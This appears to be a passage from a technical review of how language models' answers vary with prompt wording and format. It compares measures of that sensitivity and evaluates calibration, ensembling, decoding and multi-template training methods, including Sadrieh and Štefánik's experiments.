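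Sadrieh prefers to compare methods by local variance, the variance of a question's scores across templates, averaged over questions. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, it equals the prompt effect in *Brittlebench*. A question the model always gets wrong counts as perfectly stable, so Sadrieh also calculates local variance for only the questions that the model solves under at least one template. In the table, this removes question D and raises the result from 0.125 to 0.167. But a model that guesses under 15 templates will solve almost every two-option question at least once, so this correction would exclude few of them.

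### Measures that need no correct answers

All the measures so far require someone to know the correct answers, which a developer with a new task may not have. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that compares only the model's own answers. If xᵢ is one of N versions of a prompt, yᵢ is the model's answer to it and Lᵢ is the length of that answer in tokens, the index for one question is:

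ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) · |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|

ψ measures how much the probability of each answer changes, on average, when a different version of the prompt comes before it. Suppose a model answers "Venus" to one version with a probability of 52% and "Mars" to another with a probability of 49%. With the versions swapped, the probabilities are 44% for "Venus" and 41% for "Mars". If each answer is a single token, the changes in log probability are 0.167 and 0.178, so ψ is their average, 0.17.

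For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, Chatterjee and colleagues measured an average index of 0.083 for spelling errors and 1.12 for changes of template. This means that the probability of an answer typically changes by a factor of 1.09 per token with spelling errors and about 3 with a change of template. The index also captures changes that leave the answer the same, such as a fall in its probability from 95% to 60%. But calculating it requires access to the probabilities, which the companies behind commercial models don't always provide.

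A simpler option is to count the answers. In a classification task with C classes, let p(c) be the proportion of prompt versions under which the model chooses class c. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define sensitivity as the entropy of these proportions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

S = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) / ln C

With two classes and ten prompts, S is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.47 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly.

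They combine sensitivity with consistency, which, unlike sensitivity, requires the correct labels. Consistency compares the proportions for two examples of the same class and equals 1 when they are identical. If sensitivity and consistency are both high, rewording the prompt causes similar mistakes throughout the class, so a better prompt may help. If consistency is low, different examples go wrong under different wordings, and the problem may be the model.

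Low sensitivity does not guarantee accuracy. When Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 70B sort scientific texts into seven classes, its average sensitivity was only 0.043, but it classified 63% of the texts correctly.

### Choosing a measure

Suppose two methods have the following accuracies over the same five formats:

| | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracies (%) | 61, 62, 62, 62, 63 | 66, 68, 70, 72, 74 | |
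| Average | 62 | 70 | B |
| Worst-template score | 61 | 66 | B |
| Spread | 2 | 8 | A |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 | 3.2 | A |
| Drop rate from best to worst format | 3% | 11% | A |

A is better on three measures, but B's worst format is better than A's best, so anyone who wants correct answers should choose B. A's small spread would help someone compare scores obtained with different formats, because a four-point difference would be unlikely to come from the format. But spread should never be the only measure, because a model that always chose the same class would have a spread of zero.

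The right measure depends on what the reader of the result needs to know:

| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How well will the model do for a typical user who writes their own prompt? | Average accuracy over prompts |
| How bad could it be with an unlucky prompt? | Worst-template score, with the number of templates |
| How far could the format alone move a published score? | Standard deviation, or spread with the number of formats |
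| How much do typos cost? | Performance drop rate |
| Would another prompt change the order of a leaderboard? | Rank correlation |
| Will the same question be right under one wording and wrong under another? | Prompt effect or local variance |
| How stable are the answers when nobody knows the correct ones? | Entropy of the answers, or the *POSIX* index |

Rankings of real methods also depend on the measure. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that training on all templates of an example in the same batch gave a smaller spread than using one template per batch, mainly because the best template got worse, while the worst improved little. In the thesis, Sadrieh tested two methods that reconcile conflicting training signals from different templates. On the two small models, the methods roughly halved the local variance on solvable questions but did not have the highest worst-template scores.

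## How do the methods that leave the model unchanged work?

Batch Calibration, Template Ensembles and Sensitivity-Aware Decoding are applied when the model answers and don't change its weights, so a user can add them to a finished model and later remove them. Sadrieh points out that the extra work must be repeated for every new task or question, and that the sensitivity returns once the user stops applying the method. All three also need the probability of each answer option, which open models provide but commercial services often withhold.

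To see what each method can correct, take questions with two options, A and B. (The worked examples in this section are invented.) Call the log-probability of A minus that of B the margin. The model chooses A when the margin is positive and B when it is negative. The margin for question i under format j has three parts:

dᵢⱼ = mᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here mᵢ is question i's average margin over all formats, bⱼ is the push towards one option that format j gives to every question equally, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining effect of format j on question i. Batch Calibration removes bⱼ. Template Ensembles shrink both bⱼ and eᵢⱼ. Sensitivity-Aware Decoding doesn't directly target either.

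### Batch Calibration

A model can favour an option for reasons unrelated to the question. Zhou and colleagues list three known biases: towards the most frequent answer in the solved examples, the answer nearest the end of those examples, and words that were common in the training data.

Earlier methods estimated such a bias by giving the model an empty question. Contextual calibration, which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), uses "N/A" as the question and treats any preference the model still shows as bias. This can work badly on tasks that compare two texts. If both texts are "N/A", the model may reasonably favour the answer that they match, and the correction then penalises that answer on every question. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, Zhou and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's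 accuracy from 81% to 57%.

Batch Calibration estimates the bias from real questions instead:

1. Run the model once on each question and record the log-probability of every option.
2. Average each option's log-probability over the batch.
3. Subtract that average from the option's log-probability on each question, and choose the option with the highest result.

As a formula, with M questions in the batch and C for everything else in the prompt:

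ŷᵢ = argmax over y of [ log p(y | xᵢ, C) − (1/M) Σₖ log p(y | xₖ, C) ]

The method needs no labels and no model runs beyond the one that each question requires anyway.

#### A worked example

The table gives the margins for four questions under three formats. Format 2 adds 0.8 to the log-probability of A on every question. Format 3 adds 0.2 on questions 1 and 2, 2.0 on question 3 and 0.8 on question 4, which also averages 0.8.

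| Question | Correct option | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 2, calibrated | Format 3 | Format 3, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | B | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | B | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Average margin | | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Correct answers | | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Under format 2, the model gets question 3 wrong. Subtracting the average of 0.8 restores the exact margins of format 1, which corrects the answer. Under format 3, the same subtraction leaves question 3 wrong and also makes the answer to question 2 wrong, so the model gets fewer answers right than it did before the subtraction.

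The general result follows from subtracting the batch average from the margin:

dᵢⱼ − d̄ⱼ = (mᵢ − m̄) + (eᵢⱼ − ēⱼ)

The constant push bⱼ has gone, whatever its size. The question-specific effects remain, apart from their average.

Sadrieh's interaction fraction of 54% comes from the quality of the answers, not from log-probabilities, so it doesn't measure how much sensitivity Batch Calibration must leave behind. For example, a format that pushes the model towards A by a constant amount helps it on questions where A is correct and hurts it where B is correct. This looks like an interaction between format and question in the scores, but Batch Calibration would remove it completely.

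#### Does the benchmark use the original estimator?

Zhou and colleagues define their scores as logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, while Seleznyov and colleagues average log-probabilities. Both always lead to the same choice. An option's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every option of a given question. Using log-probabilities therefore shifts all the options' scores by one amount and all their batch averages by another, so the highest-scoring option stays the same.

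The original text can also be read another way, because Zhou and colleagues describe the correction as dividing each probability by the option's prior, which a reader might estimate by averaging the probabilities themselves. This gives a different result because the log of an average is not the same as the average of the logs. In the example, the average probability of A under format 2 is 66%, which gives a correction of ln(0.662 / 0.338) = 0.67 instead of 0.8. The corresponding correction under format 1 is −0.01, so about 0.12 of the original push of 0.8 would remain.

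The benchmark's formula is probably the intended one, since Zhou and colleagues' appendix calls the correction a "log-probability term". Seleznyov and colleagues are also slightly inconsistent, because their results section describes subtracting the mean probability, while their formula takes the mean of the log-probabilities.

#### What the batch must look like

The subtraction removes m̄ as well as bⱼ, so the method assumes that the average preference in the batch is bias. This assumption is reasonable when each option is correct about equally often. If A is the correct answer to most questions, a good model will have a positive average margin under any format, and subtracting it pushes correct answers towards B. Seleznyov and colleagues found that the method performs worse when one class dominates.

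Small batches can be unbalanced by chance. If batches of ten questions are drawn from a balanced two-option task, 34% of them will have one option correct at least seven times. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless report strong results with about ten unlabelled questions, whereas prototypical calibration, which fits a cluster to each class, needed more than 500 to become stable. In their main experiments, they computed the correction only after the model had processed the whole test set.

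For questions that arrive gradually, one proposal is to estimate the correction with a running average. After n small batches, the next batch gets a weight of 1/(n + 1). The user can answer early questions without waiting, but their correction is rougher, so the same question may get different answers depending on when it arrives.

Zhou and colleagues also offer a version for users with labelled data, which multiplies the correction by a strength γ. A γ of 0 turns calibration off, and a γ of 1 gives the ordinary method. Choosing γ with 128 labelled examples per class raised average accuracy on PaLM 2-S from 74.3% to 75.3%. Most of the gain came from a few tasks, and accuracy fell slightly on all three rounds of ANLI.

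#### The original claims

In the 2023 experiments, each prompt included one solved example per class, and results were averaged over five choices of examples. Across 13 tasks, Batch Calibration raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% on PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% on PaLM 2-L. It beat the three older calibration methods on both models. On PaLM 2-L, accuracy rose from 65% to 88% on QNLI but fell by about three points on each of two paraphrase tasks. With no solved examples, the average gain on PaLM 2-S was only one point.

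These are mostly claims about accuracy. The evidence on templates comes from a single task, RTE, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Zhou and colleagues published the results for all ten templates, from which one can calculate the following:

| PaLM 2-S on RTE, ten templates | Uncalibrated | Batch Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 81.7 | 83.8 |
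| Worst-template score (%) | 76.9 | 80.9 |
| Spread (points) | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The worst and best templates both improved by four points, and the variation between templates hardly changed. RTE has only 277 test questions, so this is weak evidence in either direction. Still, the original paper gave little reason to expect the variation to fall much.

The method did much better when Zhou and colleagues changed the words that stand for the answers, for example by replacing "yes" and "no" with a tick and a cross. Over ten such pairs, average accuracy rose from 71% to 81%. This fits the mechanism well, because a model may give one symbol a higher probability than another whatever the question, and subtraction cancels that kind of constant bias.

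### Template Ensembles

For a question x in N formats, an ensemble chooses the option with the highest average probability:

ŷ = argmax over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, fⱼ)

With a template ensemble, the user writes the question and the solved examples in each of N formats, so every question takes N runs. Unlike Batch Calibration, this method works for a single query. Voronov and colleagues found that accuracy usually stopped improving much at four or five formats, and that smaller ensembles were less reliable because one poor template could lower their accuracy.

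#### Why averaging helps

Suppose that the probability of the correct option varies from format to format with standard deviation σ, and that the deviations of any two formats have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then:

σ²/N + (1 − 1/N) ρσ²

The first part shrinks as the ensemble grows. The other part approaches ρσ² and sets a floor, as these figures show:

| Correlation between formats | Standard deviation with five formats | With a very large number |
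|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45σ | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.66σ | 0.55σ |
| 0.5 | 0.77σ | 0.71σ |
| 0.8 | 0.92σ | 0.89σ |

At a correlation of 0.8, five times the computation removes only 8% of the variation. A user could easily get a correlation this high by choosing similar formats, such as five that all have a colon after capitalised field names. All five would then tend to do well or badly together, depending on whether colons suit the model. Drawing formats independently from a wide range avoids the problem.

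Averaging over formats, even independent ones, cannot correct a mistake that the model makes under most of them, because that mistake is part of mᵢ, which averaging does not change. An ensemble makes the model more consistent, but its answers can still be wrong.

Averaging over formats can raise or lower accuracy. If the probability of the correct option in a two-option task is normally distributed across formats, with a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 15 points, a single random format gives the correct answer 63% of the time, and an average over five independent formats gives it 77% of the time. If the mean is 45% instead, averaging lowers the rate from 37% to 23%. Whether overall accuracy rises therefore depends on how many questions the model gets right under a typical format.

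#### Confident mistakes

Averaging gives more influence to formats under which the model is more certain, which can help. If the model assigns the correct option a probability of 45% under three formats and 90% under two, the average is 63% and the ensemble is right, even though most of the formats produce the wrong answer.

The same property makes the method fragile. If four formats give the correct option 60% and the fifth gives it 5%, the average is 49% and the ensemble is wrong, although four of its five members are right. Seleznyov and colleagues examined the individual members of their ensembles and found cases where one badly performing format distorted the average. A majority vote would resist a single outlier, but Voronov and colleagues dropped voting after early experiments because it did poorly on tasks with many classes.

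The method therefore assumes that most formats lead the model towards the correct answer, that their errors differ, and that very confident errors are rare.

#### The original claims

In 2024, Voronov and colleagues reported that ensembles of five raised accuracy for every model they tested and made accuracy vary less in most set-ups. The table shows the average accuracy and standard deviation from some of their tests, using prompts containing two solved examples. SST-2 is the film-review task mentioned earlier, and in TREC the model sorts questions by the kind of answer required.

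| Model and dataset | One template (%) | Ensemble of five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, SST-2 | 83 ± 14 | 95 ± 1 |
| Falcon 40B, SST-2 | 79 ± 17 | 93 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B, SST-2 | 73 ± 17 | 81 ± 16 |
| Llama 2 13B, TREC | 32 ± 9 | 45 ± 11 |
| Llama 2 70B, TREC | 41 ± 7 | 42 ± 9 |

For the first two models, the variation almost disappears. It falls by far more than the 55% that averaging independent errors of equal size would give, which is possible because the ensemble's accuracy is not an average of its members' accuracies. Once the averaged probabilities favour the correct option on nearly every question, accuracy can vary only slightly.

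The standard deviations went up on TREC, but each comes from only five random draws, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. A change from 7 to 9 points could be due to chance, but a fall from 17 to 1 is too large for chance to explain.

Voronov and colleagues also combined ensembles with contextual calibration. For Falcon 40B on SST-2, calibration alone raised the average from 79% to 87%, and adding the ensemble raised it to 95%. This fits the three parts of the margin, since calibration removes each format's constant push and averaging then shrinks the question-specific effects that calibration cannot remove. Batch Calibration could replace contextual calibration in this combination, but it would require N runs per question and a separate batch average for each format. Seleznyov and colleagues tested the methods only one at a time.

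### Sensitivity-Aware Decoding

In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych started from the idea that an answer that changes easily is less likely to be correct. The method disturbs the input several times, measures how much the score of each candidate answer varies, and subtracts a penalty:

ŷ = argmax over y of [ α P(y | x) − (1 − α) s(y) ]

P(y | x) is the probability of answer y for the undisturbed input, s(y) is the variance of its score over the disturbed copies, and α sets the balance between them. The published formula shows the penalty as s, but it must differ between answers, because subtracting the same amount from all of them would not change their ranking. The original used five runs to estimate the penalty.

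In the benchmark, α was 0.7. Suppose that answer A has a probability of 41% and answer B 40%, with the rest going to a third option. Over five disturbed copies, A's probability takes the values 55%, 15%, 60%, 20% and 50%, while B's stays between 35% and 44%. The variances are 0.035 and about 0.001:

- A: 0.7 × 0.41 − 0.3 × 0.035 = 0.277
- B: 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.280

B wins, although A was slightly more probable.

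#### The scale of the penalty

The result depends heavily on whether s is a variance of probabilities, as in this example, or of logits, as in the original. At a weight of 0.7, B overtakes A only if A's lead is smaller than 3/7 of the difference between their penalties. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so the method can never overturn a lead of more than 11 percentage points. Even reaching that limit would require A's probability to swing between 0% and 100%. With logits, the variance has no upper limit, so the penalty can overturn much larger leads. If A's logit has a standard deviation of 1.5 and B's has one of 0.5, the variances differ by 2.0, which is enough to overturn a lead of up to about 86 points.

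Seleznyov and colleagues describe their penalty only as the variance of "predictions", without saying whether these are probabilities. If they were, the weight borrowed from the original method would have made the penalty far weaker than in that method.

In two-option tasks, the penalty has no effect if the probabilities of A and B add up to 100% on every copy, because B then falls by as much as A rises and their variances are identical. The method can only make a difference in these tasks if it uses logits or probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which also cover other words.

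#### Are sensitive answers more often wrong?

The main evidence for the assumption is a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and sensitivity, which Lu, Schuff and Gurevych found across combinations of models and prompts. It is weaker support than it looks:

- It compares averages over whole datasets. The method needs to know which of several answers to one question is better, and a relation between averages need not hold there.
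- Some of the prompts contained the correct answer. Most models then scored very high and hardly varied, which strengthens the correlation without saying much about ordinary questions.
- The figure of −0.88 comes from sampling answers at random from the most probable tokens. With greedy decoding, which the method is supposed to improve, the correlation was −0.55.

*ProSA* (2024) offers some evidence for this assumption at the level of single questions. In tests of three models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, answers varied less between prompts when the model was more confident. This also suggests that the penalty may add little, since the formula already rewards confidence through P(y | x).

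The method penalises a model for changing its answer even when the change in the input has changed the correct answer. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the model must say whether a given word is the longest in a sentence, and replacing a few words at random can easily change the correct answer. The same can happen with any question whose answer depends on a single word, such as "not". At the benchmark's replacement rate of 15%, the probability that a particular token is replaced in at least one of five copies is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%.

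#### The original claims and the simplified test

In 2023, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych reported that the method works best with prompts that contain no instruction. They compared it with greedy decoding on five models, five datasets and three kinds of prompt. The method was more accurate in 25 of the 75 comparisons, equally accurate in 6 and less accurate in 44. With the prompts that contained no instruction, it was more accurate in 11 of 25 comparisons and less accurate in 11.

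Even these results overstate the method's benefit. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the highest accuracy that any of them reached, but a user without labelled data could not tell which weight was best. Several of the gains also came where the model's accuracy was very low. On one task with three options, accuracy rose from 3.4% to 9.2%, while guessing would score about 33%. Flan-T5-11B, often the most accurate model in the comparison, did worse with the method in 11 of 15 cases, and its accuracy on SST-2 with an instruction fell from 96% to 90%.

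Results from the benchmark's simplified version cannot settle how well the original method works, partly because the two change the input in such different ways. The original keeps some words and generates replacement text around them. In a check of 223 generated questions from one dataset, 44 were too garbled to be useful. The benchmark's version uses random tokens, which are much more likely to produce nonsense, and a model's reaction to nonsense may reveal little about its reaction to a slightly different question.

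The two tests also had different aims. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych measured whether the penalty improves accuracy under a given prompt, and they report no results on the method's spread across formats. A low penalty means that an answer survives changes to the content of the question. The original experiments did not test whether such an answer also survives a change from "Question:" to "QUESTION-".

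## Can a model be trained to ignore wording and format?

Calibration and ensembles correct a model's answers but leave the model as sensitive as before. Training could remove the sensitivity itself, and a model that had learned to treat two templates alike would need no correction or extra runs. Researchers have tried training on many templates, penalising differences in output probabilities between templates, making the model's internal vectors for different templates more similar, and changing how the training updates combine.

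### Training on many templates

Fine-tuning lowers a number called the loss. For a prompt x and a correct answer y with T tokens, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

L_CE = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is zero when the model gives every correct token a probability of 100%, and it grows as those probabilities fall. For each weight, the software calculates a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. It then adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

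If every training prompt uses the same template, the model can lower its loss partly by learning features of that template. Learning those features helps less if the same questions also appear in other templates. The loss is lowest when the model answers correctly under all the templates, even though the loss formula doesn't compare one template with another.

The weights change after each batch of prompts, so it may matter which templates share a batch. In the invented example below, each batch holds four prompts. The numbers stand for questions and the letters for templates.

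| Way of building batches | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single template | 1a, 2a, 3a, 4a | 5a, 6a, 7a, 8a |
| All shuffled | 3b, 1d, 7a, 3c | 5a, 2d, 8b, 1a |
| All in one batch | 1a, 1b, 1c, 1d | 2a, 2b, 2c, 2d |
| One template per batch | 1a, 2a, 3a, 4a | 1b, 2b, 3b, 4b |

### Adding a consistency loss

The consistency loss introduced earlier comes from PPCL, short for prompt perturbation consistency learning. For an original prompt and a rewritten version, the complete formula is:

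L = λ₁ L_CE(original) + λ₂ L_CE(rewritten) + λ₃ JS(p, q)

Here p and q are the model's probabilities for the two versions, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and the λs are weights. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far p and q lie from their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Suppose the model assigns the correct option a probability of 80% under one template and 40% under the other, and the rest goes to a single wrong option. This example is invented, as are the other small calculations in this section. The midpoint of the two distributions is 60% for the correct option and 40% for the wrong one, which gives a divergence of 0.086. The two cross-entropies are 0.22 and 0.92. With all weights set to 1, the total loss is 1.23, and the divergence penalty is only 7% of it.

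The penalty also overlaps with the rest of the loss. If both cross-entropies are close to zero, the model gives the correct answer almost all the probability on both versions, so the divergence is also close to zero. The penalty can therefore add to the loss only where the model is still unsure.

The original method compared a clean prompt with a disturbed one. A set of equally valid templates has no clean version, so Sadrieh averaged the divergence over all pairs, which is ten pairs per question for five templates.

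### Pulling the vectors together

CoIN, or contrastive instruction tuning, works on the model's internal vectors. It uses groups of four prompts, each followed by its correct answer:

- a question in some template, called the anchor;
- the same question in a second template;
- a different question in the anchor's template;
- a different question in a third template.

If h is the anchor's vector, h⁺ the vector for the same question and h⁻ either of the vectors for a different question, the added loss is:

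L_ctr = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.05, the usual value, and the anchor has a similarity of 0.90 with a rewording of its own question and 0.95 and 0.60 with the two different questions. The loss is 1.31, mainly because the different question in the same template, at 0.95, is too close to the anchor. If training swaps the 0.90 and the 0.95, the loss falls to 0.31.

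### A test on unseen tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik compared these methods on four base models, which had not been instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B but used LoRA on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The 48 training datasets cover question answering, summarisation, and the classification of sentiment, topics and paraphrases. The 11 test datasets cover other tasks, such as deciding whether one text follows from another or whom a pronoun refers to.

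The templates come from PromptSource, a public collection of human-written prompts, and differ in much more than layout. For a question about why someone couldn't see a cinema screen, one template describes the situation and asks for the best option. Another lists both options first and then leaves a sentence unfinished after "because". Each test dataset has 5 to 15 templates, none of which the models saw in training.

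The table shows the worst-template scores, measured by Rouge-L:

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3-8B (LoRA) | Llama 3.1 8B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.308 | 0.210 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
| Single template, five passes | 0.354 | 0.242 | not tested | not tested |
| All shuffled | 0.406 | 0.310 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
| All in one batch | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| One template per batch | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
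| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.302 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

On the two small models, every method with several templates beat the single template, even with five passes through the data. Compared with using one template per batch, putting all templates in one batch gave slightly higher worst scores on both models but lower averages.

The larger models gained less. On Llama 3.1 8B, all three simple ways of mixing templates lowered the worst score. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest this model had less room to improve, and note that its validation scores barely rose after the first 1,000 steps.

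They conclude that PPCL and CoIN rarely justify their complexity, and the results on the small models support this. The results on the 8B models are less clear. PPCL and CoIN had a higher worst score than one template per batch in three of four comparisons, and CoIN had the best average of any method on Qwen3-8B. The conclusion holds for the larger models mainly because some simple method usually did as well, but the method differed from model to model, so someone who had to choose in advance could easily have picked the wrong one.

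The remaining gap between the best and worst template is 40% to 57% of performance, but the top of that range comes from the single-template baseline. Averaging the published scores over the four models gives a gap of 56% for that baseline and 40% to 47% for the methods that use several templates. The robustness methods therefore reduced the relative gap by 17% to 29%.

### Why the added losses helped so little

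Sadrieh and Štefánik checked whether each added loss had changed the quantity it penalises. For PPCL, they measured the divergence between templates on new questions from the training datasets and then on the unseen tasks. These are the results for the first answer token on Llama 3.2 1B:

| Training | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| All shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 |
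| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

PPCL produced the most consistent probabilities across templates on familiar tasks but the least consistent on unseen ones. Shuffling the templates removed most of the divergence on familiar tasks, leaving little for the penalty to reduce. Training on a single template gave the lowest divergence on unseen tasks but also the lowest worst-template score, so for this model, agreement between templates was a poor indicator of answer quality.

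CoIN failed in another way. Its loss applies to the vector at the last token of the answer. At that token, CoIN separated same-question prompts from different-question prompts by 0.74 to 0.79 on the unseen tasks, compared with at most 0.063 for any other method. But the model starts its answer from the last token of the prompt. There, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best simple method.

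Sadrieh tried the obvious fix, applying the loss at the end of the prompt, on the two small models. Separation there rose from 0.21 to 0.61 on Llama and from 0.08 to 0.61 on Qwen, but the average Rouge-L score fell by 0.4 points on Llama and 4.4 on Qwen. Across methods, better separation at the end of the prompt went with higher scores, but training for it directly didn't raise them.

Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune the weights of the added losses for each model, which could have affected their results. They reply that both losses clearly changed what they were meant to change. That rules out weights too small to have any effect, but weights that are too large would also produce that change and could harm everything else. They also tested only one method of each type, on models of up to 8 billion parameters and mostly on tasks with short answers.

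### Do templates pull the weights in different directions?

To explain why batch composition matters, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the two Llama models with all templates in one batch and calculated a separate gradient for each template. For 57% of the trainable parameters in the 1B model and 64% in the 8B model, at least two templates had gradients with opposite signs. Averaging the gradients cancelled 18% to 20% of their size. These conflicts were most common in the early layers. In the 8B model, they affected 81% of the attention parameters in the first block of layers and 57% in the last.

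The percentages make the conflict look larger than it is, because a parameter counts as conflicting if even one template's gradient points the opposite way from the others, however small that gradient is. If the directions were random, 94% of parameters would count with five templates. The templates' gradients therefore agree far more than they would by chance, and their average cosine similarity was about 0.54. Gradients for different questions in the same template must also conflict to some degree, so the percentages would be more informative alongside the same measurement for questions.

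A batch that holds every template of a question also has room for fewer questions. This loss of variety could explain lower averages even if the templates don't conflict.

#### Merging the gradients

Sadrieh tested the idea more directly by removing the conflict. The two methods in the thesis, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, adapt techniques for combining separately trained models. Both replace the plain average of the templates' gradients. Prompt-TIES has three steps:

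1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of its gradients to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up what remains and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. Average only the gradients with that sign and ignore the others.

Suppose four templates give one parameter gradients of 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and 0.01. The plain average is 0.13. Prompt-TIES might set the 0.01 to zero. The remaining gradients have a positive sum, so the method drops the third template's −0.5 and averages 0.6 and 0.4. The result is 0.5, almost four times the plain average.

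Prompt-DARE changes only the first step, where it drops a random 20% of the gradients and divides the others by 0.8 to keep their expected size the same. Both methods must hold a gradient for every template in memory, so six templates require six times as much gradient memory as ordinary training.

The results below are for the fully fine-tuned models. The variance is the local variance on solvable questions, where lower is better.

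| Training | Llama 3.2 1B: average | Worst | Variance | Qwen3-0.6B: average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one batch | 0.504 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.111 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.500 | 0.304 | 0.067 | 0.541 | 0.440 | 0.056 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.481 | 0.331 | 0.063 | 0.540 | 0.441 | 0.056 |

The variance fell by almost half, but the averages did not rise. If conflicting gradients had caused the lower averages, removing the conflict should have raised them. The thesis therefore supports a link between conflict and unstable answers but not between conflict and low accuracy.

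Stable answers can be wrong. Sadrieh picked six questions on which an ordinary multi-template model had been very unstable. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

The measured benefit also depends on the scoring method. When Sadrieh scored the same models by probability ranking, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance only from 0.170 to 0.151 on Llama and from 0.064 to 0.063 on Qwen. These figures aren't quite comparable with the Rouge-L ones, since Rouge-L gives partial credit, but most of the benefit seems to be in what the models write rather than in which option they rate most probable.

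The advantage disappeared on the 8B models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, citing earlier work in which separately trained LoRA matrices did not share a coordinate system. That work is only loosely comparable, because here all the gradients are computed for the same matrices at the same point in training. The larger models also started with a variance of only about 0.03, so there was less variance to remove.

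#### How stable is the ranking?

The best method differs between the thesis and the later paper. In the thesis, shuffling all templates gave the highest average of the simple methods on three of the four models, and Sadrieh recommends it over one template per batch. Some scores also changed a lot between the two. On Llama 3.2 1B, CoIN's worst-template score fell from 0.384 in the July thesis to 0.302 in the September paper, while the score for one template per batch fell only from 0.369 to 0.363, which left CoIN well behind.

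The thesis used one fewer template than the other document on three of the test datasets, which could matter if the missing template was the worst. Training runs also vary by chance, which the significance tests don't capture because they resample only the test questions. Small differences between methods that use several templates are therefore weak evidence that one method is better. The advantage of several templates over one on the small models appears in both documents.

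Sadrieh trained the small models with increasing numbers of templates per dataset and found that each added template usually helped less than the one before. Training on all the templates still worked better than training on just one, even when that one was chosen with knowledge of the results. The two small models had the same best template on only about 30% of the datasets.

### Other training methods

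In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on one task at a time, using prompts written by ten language models. Each task had about 450 prompts, 400 for training and 50 for testing. The method, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, draws a prompt at random, uses it for K training steps and then draws another. The one-template-per-batch approach is modelled on this schedule.

Wei and colleagues used Llama 3 8B with LoRA at rank 8 on five tests of reasoning and reading. The averages over these tests were:

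| Training | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over 50 new prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 8.4 |
| One prompt written by a person | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| One prompt chosen by an optimiser (ZOPO) | 83.3 | 3.6 |
| PAFT, K = 4 | 87.5 | 1.3 |

This reduction is much larger than in the test on unseen tasks, but the conditions were easier: the model was tested on the task it had just been trained on, and the same ten language models wrote the training and test prompts. Every trained baseline used a single prompt, so the results show the value of training on many prompts but don't isolate the effect of the schedule. Changing K from 1 to 8 made almost no difference, which suggests that the schedule isn't important. About ten good prompts gave most of the benefit.

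Flip-Flop Consistency does not need labelled data. If a model answers "Venus" to three versions of a question and "Mars" to two, the method trains it to answer "Venus" to all five. If the majority answer is wrong, training spreads the mistake to the versions that the model had answered correctly. Sadrieh and Štefánik left Flip-Flop Consistency out of their comparison because it builds its own labels, so how it compares with PPCL and CoIN is unknown.

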